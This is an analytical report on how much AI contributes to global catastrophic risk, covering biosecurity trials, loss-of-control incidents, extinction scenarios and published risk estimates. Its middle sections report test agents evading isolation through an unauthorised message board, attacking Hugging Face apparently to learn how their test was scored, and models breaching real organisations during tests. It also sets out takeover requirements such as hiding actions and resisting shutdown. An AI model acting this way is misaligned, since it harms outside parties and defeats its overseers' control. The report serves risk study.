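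So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results leaned in AI's favour. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the trial and commented on its design, but did not control it.

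### What AI companies report about newer models

AI companies describe their 2026 models in more worrying terms. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on what the models can do, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 in July, although the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that it looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology.

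Some people have already tried to use these tools for dangerous research. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked several scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). One wanted to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and Anthropic saw signs that the work was for a military research body. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that the company could not always tell weapons research from work on vaccines.

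These reports are consistent with the trial. Its participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic considers too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology. They were also novices, who often cannot tell when a model is wrong, whereas a trained virologist can discard the bad answers. Finally, companies mostly test knowledge, planning and simulated work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test from OpenAI's system card in which GPT-6.2 had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A model could do well on that test and still be little help to someone who keeps contaminating the cells.

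AI in 2026 therefore probably helps trained people more than it helps beginners. This makes the danger smaller than if anyone with a laptop could start a pandemic, but it also means the most likely users include government weapons programmes, which have the laboratories and staff that lone attackers lack. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and outsiders cannot easily check the companies' own tests.

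Safeguards also fail in ordinary ways. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model can respond differently to the same biology questions on different days, so a good result at launch does not guarantee that it will keep refusing dangerous requests.

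### AI systems beyond anyone's control

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes this definition and divides such events into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial loss of control, a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental one, people have come to depend on AI systems that they cannot do without, or that interact too fast for anyone to intervene, but no system is deliberately resisting them.

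In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's hacking tests, around 700 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attackers were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, but that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

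Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these incidents at the end of July and a fourth hacking incident in September.

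These incidents show that agents can break into real systems without permission, and that hundreds of them can work together in a way their developer neither planned nor noticed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI only worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

However, none of the incidents meets the definition of loss of control, because the companies regained control with modest effort. The agents were trying to break into systems as part of hacking tests, and they attacked the wrong targets. Nobody died, and there is no sign that the agents were trying to hurt anyone or could have kept running for long after the companies shut them down.

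The Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the July attack, in which agents gained access to real systems and evaded oversight for several days. The attack is a reason to be less sure that AI lacks these abilities, but breaking into a company's computers is still very far from holding out against governments that can cut off the electricity.

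In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it very unlikely that its models have severe hidden tendencies to act against their developers' wishes in all kinds of situations. If they did, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It adds that it could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

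### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether and how AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try to. Their lead author describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to be a sure extinction threat, and looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

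The table shows their conclusions alongside the lower threshold for a global catastrophe. The last column is an inference from the evidence on each hazard and does not come from RAND.

| Method | Could it kill everyone, according to RAND? | Could it kill a tenth of humanity within a few years? |
|---|---|---|
| Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear weapons | Probably not, even with a nuclear winter | Yes, and a much smaller war might be enough |
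| Spreading several engineered pathogens at once | Possibly, but isolated communities would have to die too | Yes, with a far less deadly disease |
| Speeding up ordinary climate change | No | Very unlikely so soon |
| Secretly making a few hundred million tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases | Yes | Possibly, but the heat would take time to build up |

Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and RAND's researchers thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The gases in the last row would have to escape international monitoring, even though their total mass would approach the world's annual plastic production.

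RAND identified four things an AI system would need to do to carry out any of these plans. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running after society collapsed to hunt down the survivors. RAND concluded that a system lacking any one of the four would fail, so extinction could not happen by accident.

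A global catastrophe requires much less than extinction does. Killing a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive, so the AI system would not need to outlast society. It would not need a murderous goal of its own either, since a government or terrorist group could supply one. A catastrophe could also happen by accident, for example if a false alarm led to a nuclear war. The Sociable notes that RAND's report predicted considerable devastation, short of extinction, if people gave AI a destructive aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The report is a good reason to doubt that AI could easily cause extinction, but it offers little evidence on how likely AI is to cause a smaller catastrophe.

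### Sudden takeover or slow erosion

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" AI catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, which is the usual account, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or permanently cripples civilisation. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI, none catastrophic on its own, weaken economies and governments over the years until they collapse under a shock they would otherwise have survived.

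Her example is set in 2040. Automation has destroyed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and cheap household devices give hackers a way into everything. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

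Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports her point about how shocks spread, but not that they lead to collapse, because governments kept working, food kept moving and vaccines arrived within a year. COVID-19 killed about 15 million people in its first two years, 0.2% of humanity. Her scenario also depends on a long series of failures without a single recovery, and she gives no estimate of how likely that is. Most deaths in it would come from war and the loss of essential services, and AI would contribute by making those failures more likely and harder to stop.

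Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reach a similar view through the idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the standard example. They argue that AI changes the balance of power between rival states, between states and technology companies, and between states and their citizens. They also argue that it distorts the information people receive, mainly through the software that chooses what they see on social media. Polarised politicians then pass fewer useful laws, citizens who distrust their government ignore advice in a pandemic, and an arms race diverts money and attention from slower dangers such as climate change.

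The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Kasirzadeh focuses on how AI's harms build on one another, whereas Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace each harm to an existing danger. Both make the testable claim that AI reduces the capacity to respond to disasters.

### Evidence on persuasion and polarisation

The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But an online propagandist must first get people's attention, which participants in an experiment have already agreed to give.

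Attempts to measure the effect of online influence in real life have often found no effect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the Russian campaign on social media during the 2016 American election. Eady and colleagues (2023) later found no meaningful relationship between American Twitter users' exposure to that campaign and changes in their attitudes, polarisation or voting. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were already strong Republicans.

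The evidence on social media algorithms is similar. In 2020, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram with a simple chronological feed for thousands of consenting users. After three months, they were no less polarised than people who had kept the algorithm. This is evidence against a large, quick effect, but it doesn't prove that such algorithms are harmless. Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily changed its algorithm to limit misinformation around the US election, and three months may not undo the effects of years of use.

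The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,000 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. Whether AI makes the public better or worse informed will therefore depend on who uses it and for what. No study has yet shown a large net effect in either direction.

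### False information in disasters

False information matters most when people have to act quickly. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, rumours spread that the federal disaster agency was seizing land and withholding aid. The agency briefly pulled workers back in parts of North Carolina after reports of threats against them. Fake AI images of victims also circulated, but people started the most damaging rumours without AI.

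AI more clearly caused a disruption in northern England in December 2025. After a small earthquake, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Trains stopped for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge and found it undamaged, and 32 services ran late. Those delays are the only known harm so far, but a similar fake could plausibly close a port during a famine. Such images cost almost nothing to make, while inspections take staff and time.

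A pandemic could be more serious because its death toll depends on what millions of people decide to do. In an experiment by Loomba and colleagues (2021), false claims about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the share of people who said they would definitely accept one by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States. That is enough to matter if a country is close to the vaccination rate it needs. However, the claims came from people rather than AI, and the experiment didn't measure whether fewer people actually got vaccinated.

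### Concentration of power

There is better evidence that AI strengthens governments against their own citizens. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that there was less unrest afterwards. Less unrest may not help a country handle a disaster, because rulers who silence complaints may not hear about the disaster in time. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies with a free press avoid major famines partly because bad news reaches their leaders. In China's famine of 1959–61, local officials afraid to report poor harvests overstated how much grain had been grown, and the government kept taking grain from starving villages.

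Concentration of power in companies can also affect emergencies. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia during a dispute over a law that would make it pay publishers. The block also hit pages run by health departments, fire services and the national weather bureau, which Facebook had to restore. The episode was short and did not involve advanced AI, but it shows how a private dispute can interrupt public warnings when one company carries so many of them. A government that relied on a single AI company for its disaster planning would have the same weakness.

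There is little evidence that AI has weakened response capacity. Some of the mechanisms are real, but their measured effects are small, brief or absent, and most studies covered older systems. An effect that takes decades to appear would also be hard to detect in experiments that last a few months.

### When a new hazard meets an old one

India suffered a pandemic and a food crisis together in 1918. The monsoon failed, grain prices soared, and influenza killed roughly 12 to 20 million people there, more than in any other country. Hungry people were more likely to die of the disease, and sick farmers could not harvest the crops that had survived.

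A hypothetical case shows how such a combination could cross the threshold for a global catastrophe. Suppose an engineered virus would kill 6% of humanity in a well-fed world, and a food crisis would kill 1% without the virus, for a sum of 7%. If hunger makes the virus 50% deadlier, the virus kills 9%. If sickness and closed borders also double the deaths from hunger, hunger kills 2%, and the total rises to 11%. The extra four percentage points count towards the attributable shares of both causes. Overlap would reduce the total somewhat, because some people killed by the virus would otherwise have died of hunger.

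An AI system beyond human control could be most dangerous during a shortage, because stopping it could disrupt supplies further. Gruetzemacher's plan for the worst cases includes shutting down computer networks, factories and even power supplies, which he warns could itself cause a supply-chain catastrophe. A country with full warehouses might get through two weeks without networks, but if the warehouses were half-empty, the shutdown could start a famine. Leaders who knew this might wait too long to order it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends making food and electricity supplies more robust, which would also help against droughts and wars.

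Rogue AI agents that broke into a military network during a border crisis could start a war, just as a hacker from a third country could. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents as the probable attackers, but a government under attack might have only minutes to identify its attacker.

Slow erosion does almost all of its harm in combination with other hazards, because it kills few people by itself. In the earlier example of a drought, 200,000 people in the better-governed country needed help, and relief reached 90% of them. If false rumours and distrust reduced that to 80%, the number without food would double from 20,000 to 40,000. The same loss of trust might cause no deaths in a year of good harvests.

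Some catastrophes would make others less likely or less severe. A large nuclear war would destroy many of the data centres, chip factories and power stations that AI systems need, making an AI takeover less likely. A famine that stopped most travel could slow the spread of a virus. An estimate that assumed every pair of dangers made each other worse would therefore overstate the total risk.

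## What the published estimates say and what they count

Most published estimates cover one danger at a time and leave out how the dangers affect one another. They also measure different things. Some give the odds that a tenth of humanity will die, others the odds of extinction, and the newest counts years of healthy life.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal odds of an existential catastrophe, by which he means extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2024, FRI published forecasts of a smaller kind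 of nuclear catastrophe.

The newest figures come from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, whose 35 specialists presented their findings on 11 October 2026. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) reports the commission's results for AI, nuclear war and climate change. The World Economic Forum asks about 1,300 experts how severe they expect each of 33 risks to be, but it does not estimate how likely they are.

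| Source | What it estimates | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Routes counted for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | AI systems that don't share human values |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | To 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | Not asked | Catastrophes caused by AI |
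| Tournament, specialists, 2022 | The same | To 2100 | 12% | 8% | Not asked | The same |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.4% | 0.07% | Not asked | The same |
| Tournament, specialists, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | Not asked | The same |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% | Not asked | Not asked | Any future advance in AI |
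| FRI's nuclear specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | Not asked | 5% | Not asked | None |
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Healthy life years that action could save | 2025–2100 | 10.4 billion | 9.35 billion | 1.89 billion | Misuse and loss of control |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Rank by expected severity | Next 10 years | 5th | Not a separate item | Extreme weather 1st | Harmful outcomes of AI |

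None of the AI figures subtracts the disasters that AI might prevent.

### Extinction or a tenth of humanity

Ord's odds imply that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' odds for the death of a tenth of humanity imply that it is about half as dangerous.

Much of this gap comes from the choice of outcome. A nuclear war could kill billions of people but probably would not kill everyone. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. The specialists' figures imply about one in 15 for nuclear war and one in four for AI. Both groups put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters rank nuclear war first and the specialists rank AI first.

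Even that last comparison is shaky, because AI specialists gave the 12% for AI and nuclear specialists gave the 8% for nuclear war. People tend to enter a field because they think its subject is important, so each group may have overrated its own danger.

Ord's 10% estimate for AI started from the view, common among AI researchers, that AI had a roughly even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. His estimate therefore implies a one-in-five chance that such systems, if developed, would take control of the future from humanity. He counts that as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives, which helps explain why his estimate is so much higher than the tournament's. In 2024 he wrote that the risk from climate change had fallen since his book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish new odds.

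The forecasting website Metaculus has tracked similar questions since 2018. Its users first estimate the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. They then estimate the chance that, if this happens, the cause will be AI, nuclear war, an engineered organism, or climate change (including attempts to control it). Multiplying the two estimates gives the chance of a catastrophe from each cause. For example, if users estimate a 20% chance of such a fall and a 30% chance that AI would be the cause, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 6%. Users have generally rated climate change as a much less likely cause than the other three.

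The Metaculus questions assign each catastrophe to a single category. The imagined war, caused by a dispute over water and a false alarm, would probably count as nuclear war, so none of it would be attributed to AI or climate change.

### How the Lancet Commission counted healthy years

The commission's unit is the "amenable" DALY, a year of healthy life that policy could still save. For each threat it imagined a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, and took the difference between them from 2025 to 2100:

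amenable DALYs = expected DALYs in the worst plausible future − expected DALYs in the best

"Expected" means that the commission multiplied the harm from an uncertain event by the event's probability. If people would lose 12 billion healthy years to a disease in the worst future and 7 billion in the best, the commission counts the difference, 5 billion. It leaves out the other 7 billion because no plausible policy would prevent that loss. An attributable share instead compares the world as it is with a world that lacks the cause entirely.

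The commission looked at hundreds of threats and kept 17. It included two of them, malicious AI and nuclear war, because they could cause extinction. The other 15 each exceed 1 billion DALYs, about twice the toll of COVID-19. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, gives the largest figure as 23.1 billion, for obesity together with poor diet and lack of exercise. The commission expects all disease and injury to cause about 246 billion DALYs by 2100.

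Conventional armed conflict is one of the 15, so its figure is above 1 billion, which is plausible. Roughly 245,000 people died in organised violence in 2025. If each lost 45 years of life, deaths at that rate would add up to about 0.8 billion lost years by 2100, before counting hunger, disease or injury. But the forecast is probably rough. For the threats with the most data, the commission relied on the forecasting system of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, according to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026). IHME's *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (2024) acknowledged that the institute's models of war, natural disasters and migration needed improvement.

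El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* explains that the commission used expert judgement for AI and nuclear war because there was too little history to build such models. The commission's figures for these two threats are therefore much less certain than those for smoking or obesity.

### What the climate figure leaves out

According to the commission's figures, action on malicious AI could save more than five times as many healthy years as action on climate change, but this does not show that AI is five times as dangerous.

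The climate figure covers the harm, mostly from causes such as extreme heat and air pollution, that could be avoided by limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C. It omits displacement, drought and mental illness, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). Drought is the most important omission here, because failed harvests are the main way climate change could contribute to a famine or a war. The figure also stops at 2100, when the harm from past emissions would still be growing.

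The choice of 4.4°C, by contrast, raises the climate figure. It is the IPCC's best estimate of warming by late this century in its highest-emission scenario, which critics of Kemp and colleagues considered implausible. In the IPCC's middle scenario, warming reaches about 2.7°C. If harm rose in proportion to temperature, using 2.7°C instead would cut the climate figure from 1.89 billion to about 0.65 billion.

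The climate and AI figures differ more basically in how the harm occurs. Heat and dirty air would kill people every year, so the climate figure probably includes nothing that meets the definition of a global catastrophe. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* points out that no malicious use of AI has yet caused a disaster on a global scale. The AI figure of 10.4 billion years therefore comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster, and the most likely number of years lost to one by 2100 is zero.

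### What counts as malicious AI

The name "malicious AI" is somewhat misleading, because it also covers a risk that doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Infobae describes it as deliberate misuse, which fits several of the routes, including the design of biological weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. But according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission also lists loss of control to AI systems that develop dangerous goals of their own.

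AI also appears in the nuclear category. The commission lists "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" among the ways a nuclear war could start, along with international crises, accidents and terrorism. The AI list includes autonomous nuclear weapons, so the two figures may count some of the same deaths. The commission calculated each threat separately, and Dockrill warns that adding the results would count some harm more than once.

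Adding the estimates for AI, nuclear war and climate change would give a misleading measure of AI's share of the danger. AI's 10.4 billion would be 48% of the total, but that percentage would compare a probability-weighted disaster with an incomplete count of gradual harm. It would also ignore AI's benefits, although the commission calls AI's potential to improve health "enormous".

The commission does not rank the threats. Its co-chair Christopher Murray, who directs IHME, has discussed the report on a podcast. CSIS's summary of the podcast, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, calls malicious AI a "wildcard".

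### Whose odds lie behind the AI figure

Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission's odds for AI come from FRI's 2022 tournament. The superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI specialists gave 3%. A rough calculation can show which estimate better fits the 10.4 billion figure.

The calculation needs an assumption about how many healthy years are lost per death. The commission estimates that preventing nuclear war could avert 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. That is high, since a person of average age today is in their early thirties and can expect to live about 45 more years. The nuclear figure probably includes harm to survivors or assumes that many children would die. By mid-century the average person will be older, and 40 years per death may be more realistic. The table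 uses both 70 and 40 years per death and assumes a world population of 10 billion.

It also assumes that each smaller catastrophe would kill a fifth of humanity, or 2 billion people. The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, which leaves 1.7% for catastrophes short of extinction. The specialists' corresponding figure is 9%.

| Odds used | Expected deaths | DALYs at 40 per death | DALYs at 70 per death |
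|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction only | 40 million | 1.6 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Superforecasters, all AI catastrophes | 74 million | 3.0 billion | 5.2 billion |
| AI specialists, extinction only | 300 million | 12.0 billion | 21.0 billion |
| AI specialists, all AI catastrophes | 480 million | 19.2 billion | 33.6 billion |

The commission's estimate of 10.4 billion DALYs is higher than all the superforecasters' results and lower than all the specialists'. If extinction accounted for the whole estimate, the implied probability of extinction would be about 1.5% assuming 70 DALYs per death, or 2.6% assuming 40.

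The second of these is exactly the difference between the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4%. The commission may have used the specialists' odds for its worst future and the superforecasters' for its best. The match may be a coincidence, since it disappears with any other number of years per death. But if the commission did use those odds, its AI figure measures how far the two groups disagree rather than how much harm policy could prevent.

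The choice of forecasters affects the AI figure far more than the gap between AI and nuclear war in the commission's results. The commission's figure for AI is only 11% higher than its figure for nuclear war, whereas replacing the superforecasters with the specialists multiplies the AI figure by at least six. CNN reports that the commission found "wide divergence" among forecasters about AI.

The nuclear figure is easier to reconcile with other evidence. If nuclear war has a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, 133 million expected deaths would mean about 3.3 billion deaths per catastrophe. At the specialists' 8%, it would mean about 1.7 billion. Both are within the range Xia and colleagues calculated for the number of people left without food, although their method depends on a disputed amount of soot.

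### Why the forecasters did not agree

The tournament was designed to bring participants' views closer together. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with members of their own group, joined mixed teams, and then read other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

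After months of this, the two groups were still far apart on AI. Karger and colleagues considered several explanations in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Some participants put little effort into persuading the other side, and nobody could settle an argument about 2100 by checking the result. The specialists were also an unusual group. About four in ten had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with fewer than one in ten superforecasters.

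Rewards for accuracy work poorly for such questions too. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and one who gives it 10% will look equally good every year until it happens, and then nobody will be left to reward. FRI tried to get around this by also rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers. That encourages them to understand the other side's views, but it does not test whether either side is right.

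FRI tried again with a smaller group in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discussed the risk for about eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still more than 100 times the sceptics'.

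The two sides mostly agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2030, but disagreed about how quickly it would improve after that, how hard it would be to control, and how well people would respond to warning signs. When FRI asked about a much broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would do serious harm and how much, rather than whether it ever would.

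AI has progressed faster than both groups in the 2022 tournament expected. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. When FRI checked the early results that year, it found that the participants who had been more accurate so far did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The failure to foresee rapid progress is a reason to doubt the low risk estimates, but it doesn't show that the high ones are right, because getting better at mathematics doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous.

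The Lancet Commission's AI figure therefore rests on opinions formed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A tournament today might produce higher odds because AI is more capable, or lower ones if several years of wide use without a catastrophe had reassured people.

### Newer forecasts and personal odds

Some people who work on AI now give much higher odds. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10%. That is more than three times what the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Elon Musk has given a 20% chance of "annihilation", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly".

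These figures get a lot of attention, but they are hard to use. Things could go really badly without anyone dying, and Anderson's account gives no date for Amodei's odds or Musk's. Hubinger's estimate is clearer about the outcome and the timing, but it is one person's judgement. People who believe AI is dangerous may be more likely to work on its safety and to announce their odds in public. CNN reports that documents for Anthropic's stock market flotation mentioned a possible "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", but companies list risks in such documents for legal reasons and don't say how likely they are.

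Surveys of many researchers avoid some of these problems. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. However, the answers depended on the wording. When the question was limited to the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests many answers were quick guesses.

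FRI's 2024 nuclear forecasts used a shorter period and a lower threshold. The median specialist gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups' estimates of AI extinction differ by a similar factor. The smallest India–Pakistan war that Xia and colleagues simulated would exceed FRI's threshold but fall well short of a global catastrophe.

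### Importance is not probability

The World Economic Forum asks its experts to rate the severity of each risk over the next two years and the next ten. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years but 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years.

Neither rank is a probability. An expert might give the same high score to a heatwave that is almost certain to kill thousands and to an AI disaster that is very unlikely but could kill billions. The Forum also defines a global risk far more broadly than a global catastrophe. It includes anything that would harm a significant part of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so many of the experts may have been thinking of job losses rather than mass deaths.

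AI's rank also depends on how the Forum divides up the list. Misinformation, which ranked second over two years, and cyberattacks are listed separately from AI, though both are partly AI risks. If the Forum counted them under AI, AI would place much higher in the two-year ranking.

The *UN Global Risk Report 2026* also examines how risks affect one another. Based on answers from about 1,300 people, it reports 705 links between 28 risks. Since 28 risks form only 378 pairs, the report must have counted each direction separately, so that "war worsens hunger" and "hunger worsens war" are different links. That gives 756 possible links, of which respondents identified 93%.

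The average risk in this network has about 50 of its 54 possible connections, so AI's links to war, food and climate are roughly what one would expect of any risk on the list. The links would be more informative if the network showed how strong they were. War's effect on hunger is large and well documented, whereas AI's effect on the chance of war is mostly a matter of judgement, but the network records both in the same way.

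Other assessments do not give a number for AI. RAND's study for the US government (2024) treated AI partly as something that could worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but found its risk too uncertain to rate. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report covers AI only in military decisions. Neither report is a low estimate of the risk. RAND gave no rating because the evidence is poor, and the Foundation's report leaves out engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and the loss of control.

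### The missing estimate of AI's share

None of these sources estimates AI's share of compound risk. The Lancet Commission comes closest, because it emphasises that its 17 threats are interconnected, but it calculated each one separately. Estimating the share would require the same people to judge the risk of the same outcome over the same period, once with AI and once without it.

In *The Precipice*, Ord asked readers how much of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He guessed about a tenth. He did not ask the same question about AI. His 10% estimate for AI, out of a total of about 17%, covers only catastrophes in which AI itself is the danger, so its share of about 60% is not comparable to his estimate for war.

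FRI has come closer with biological weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kill more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. If an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the figure rose to 1.5%. The attributable share of that capability would be:

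(1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5 = 80%

This is well above the threshold for a main driver, but it should be treated with caution for three reasons. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is about 8,000 times smaller than a global catastrophe. A world in which AI passes the test would probably also have better laboratory equipment and more people trained in biology, so AI would not account for the whole difference. And experts have overestimated AI's practical help before, in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The experts also thought safeguards could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%, so the share depends heavily on what companies and governments do.

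The closest available figures for global catastrophe as a whole come from the tournament. The superforecasters gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 2.1% chance that AI would cause one. That makes AI's share 23%, just under the 25% threshold between a minor accelerant and a main driver. The specialists' figures were 20% and 12%, which would make AI's share 60%. The 60% is less reliable because the 20% came from specialists in all the dangers, while the 12% came from AI specialists.

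Both percentages count only the catastrophes that forecasters would attribute to AI, so they could be too low or too high. If AI contributes decisively to a tenth of the nuclear risk, and the superforecasters counted those wars as nuclear, AI's contribution rises from 2.1 to 2.5 points and its share of the total rises from 23% to 28%. If AI also prevents other catastrophes that would have added half a point to the total, the risk without AI would be 7% instead of 9%, and AI's share would fall to 22%. The forecasters didn't estimate either adjustment, but each is large enough to change whether AI counts as a main driver.

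## The arguments that AI is a main driver, a minor accelerant or a mitigating factor

No published figure establishes which of the three descriptions fits AI, so much of the dispute is about how AI would cause or prevent harm. Few participants use the terms "main driver" or "minor accelerant". Most write about extinction or about harm from AI in general, so assigning them a position takes some interpretation.

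### The case for a main driver

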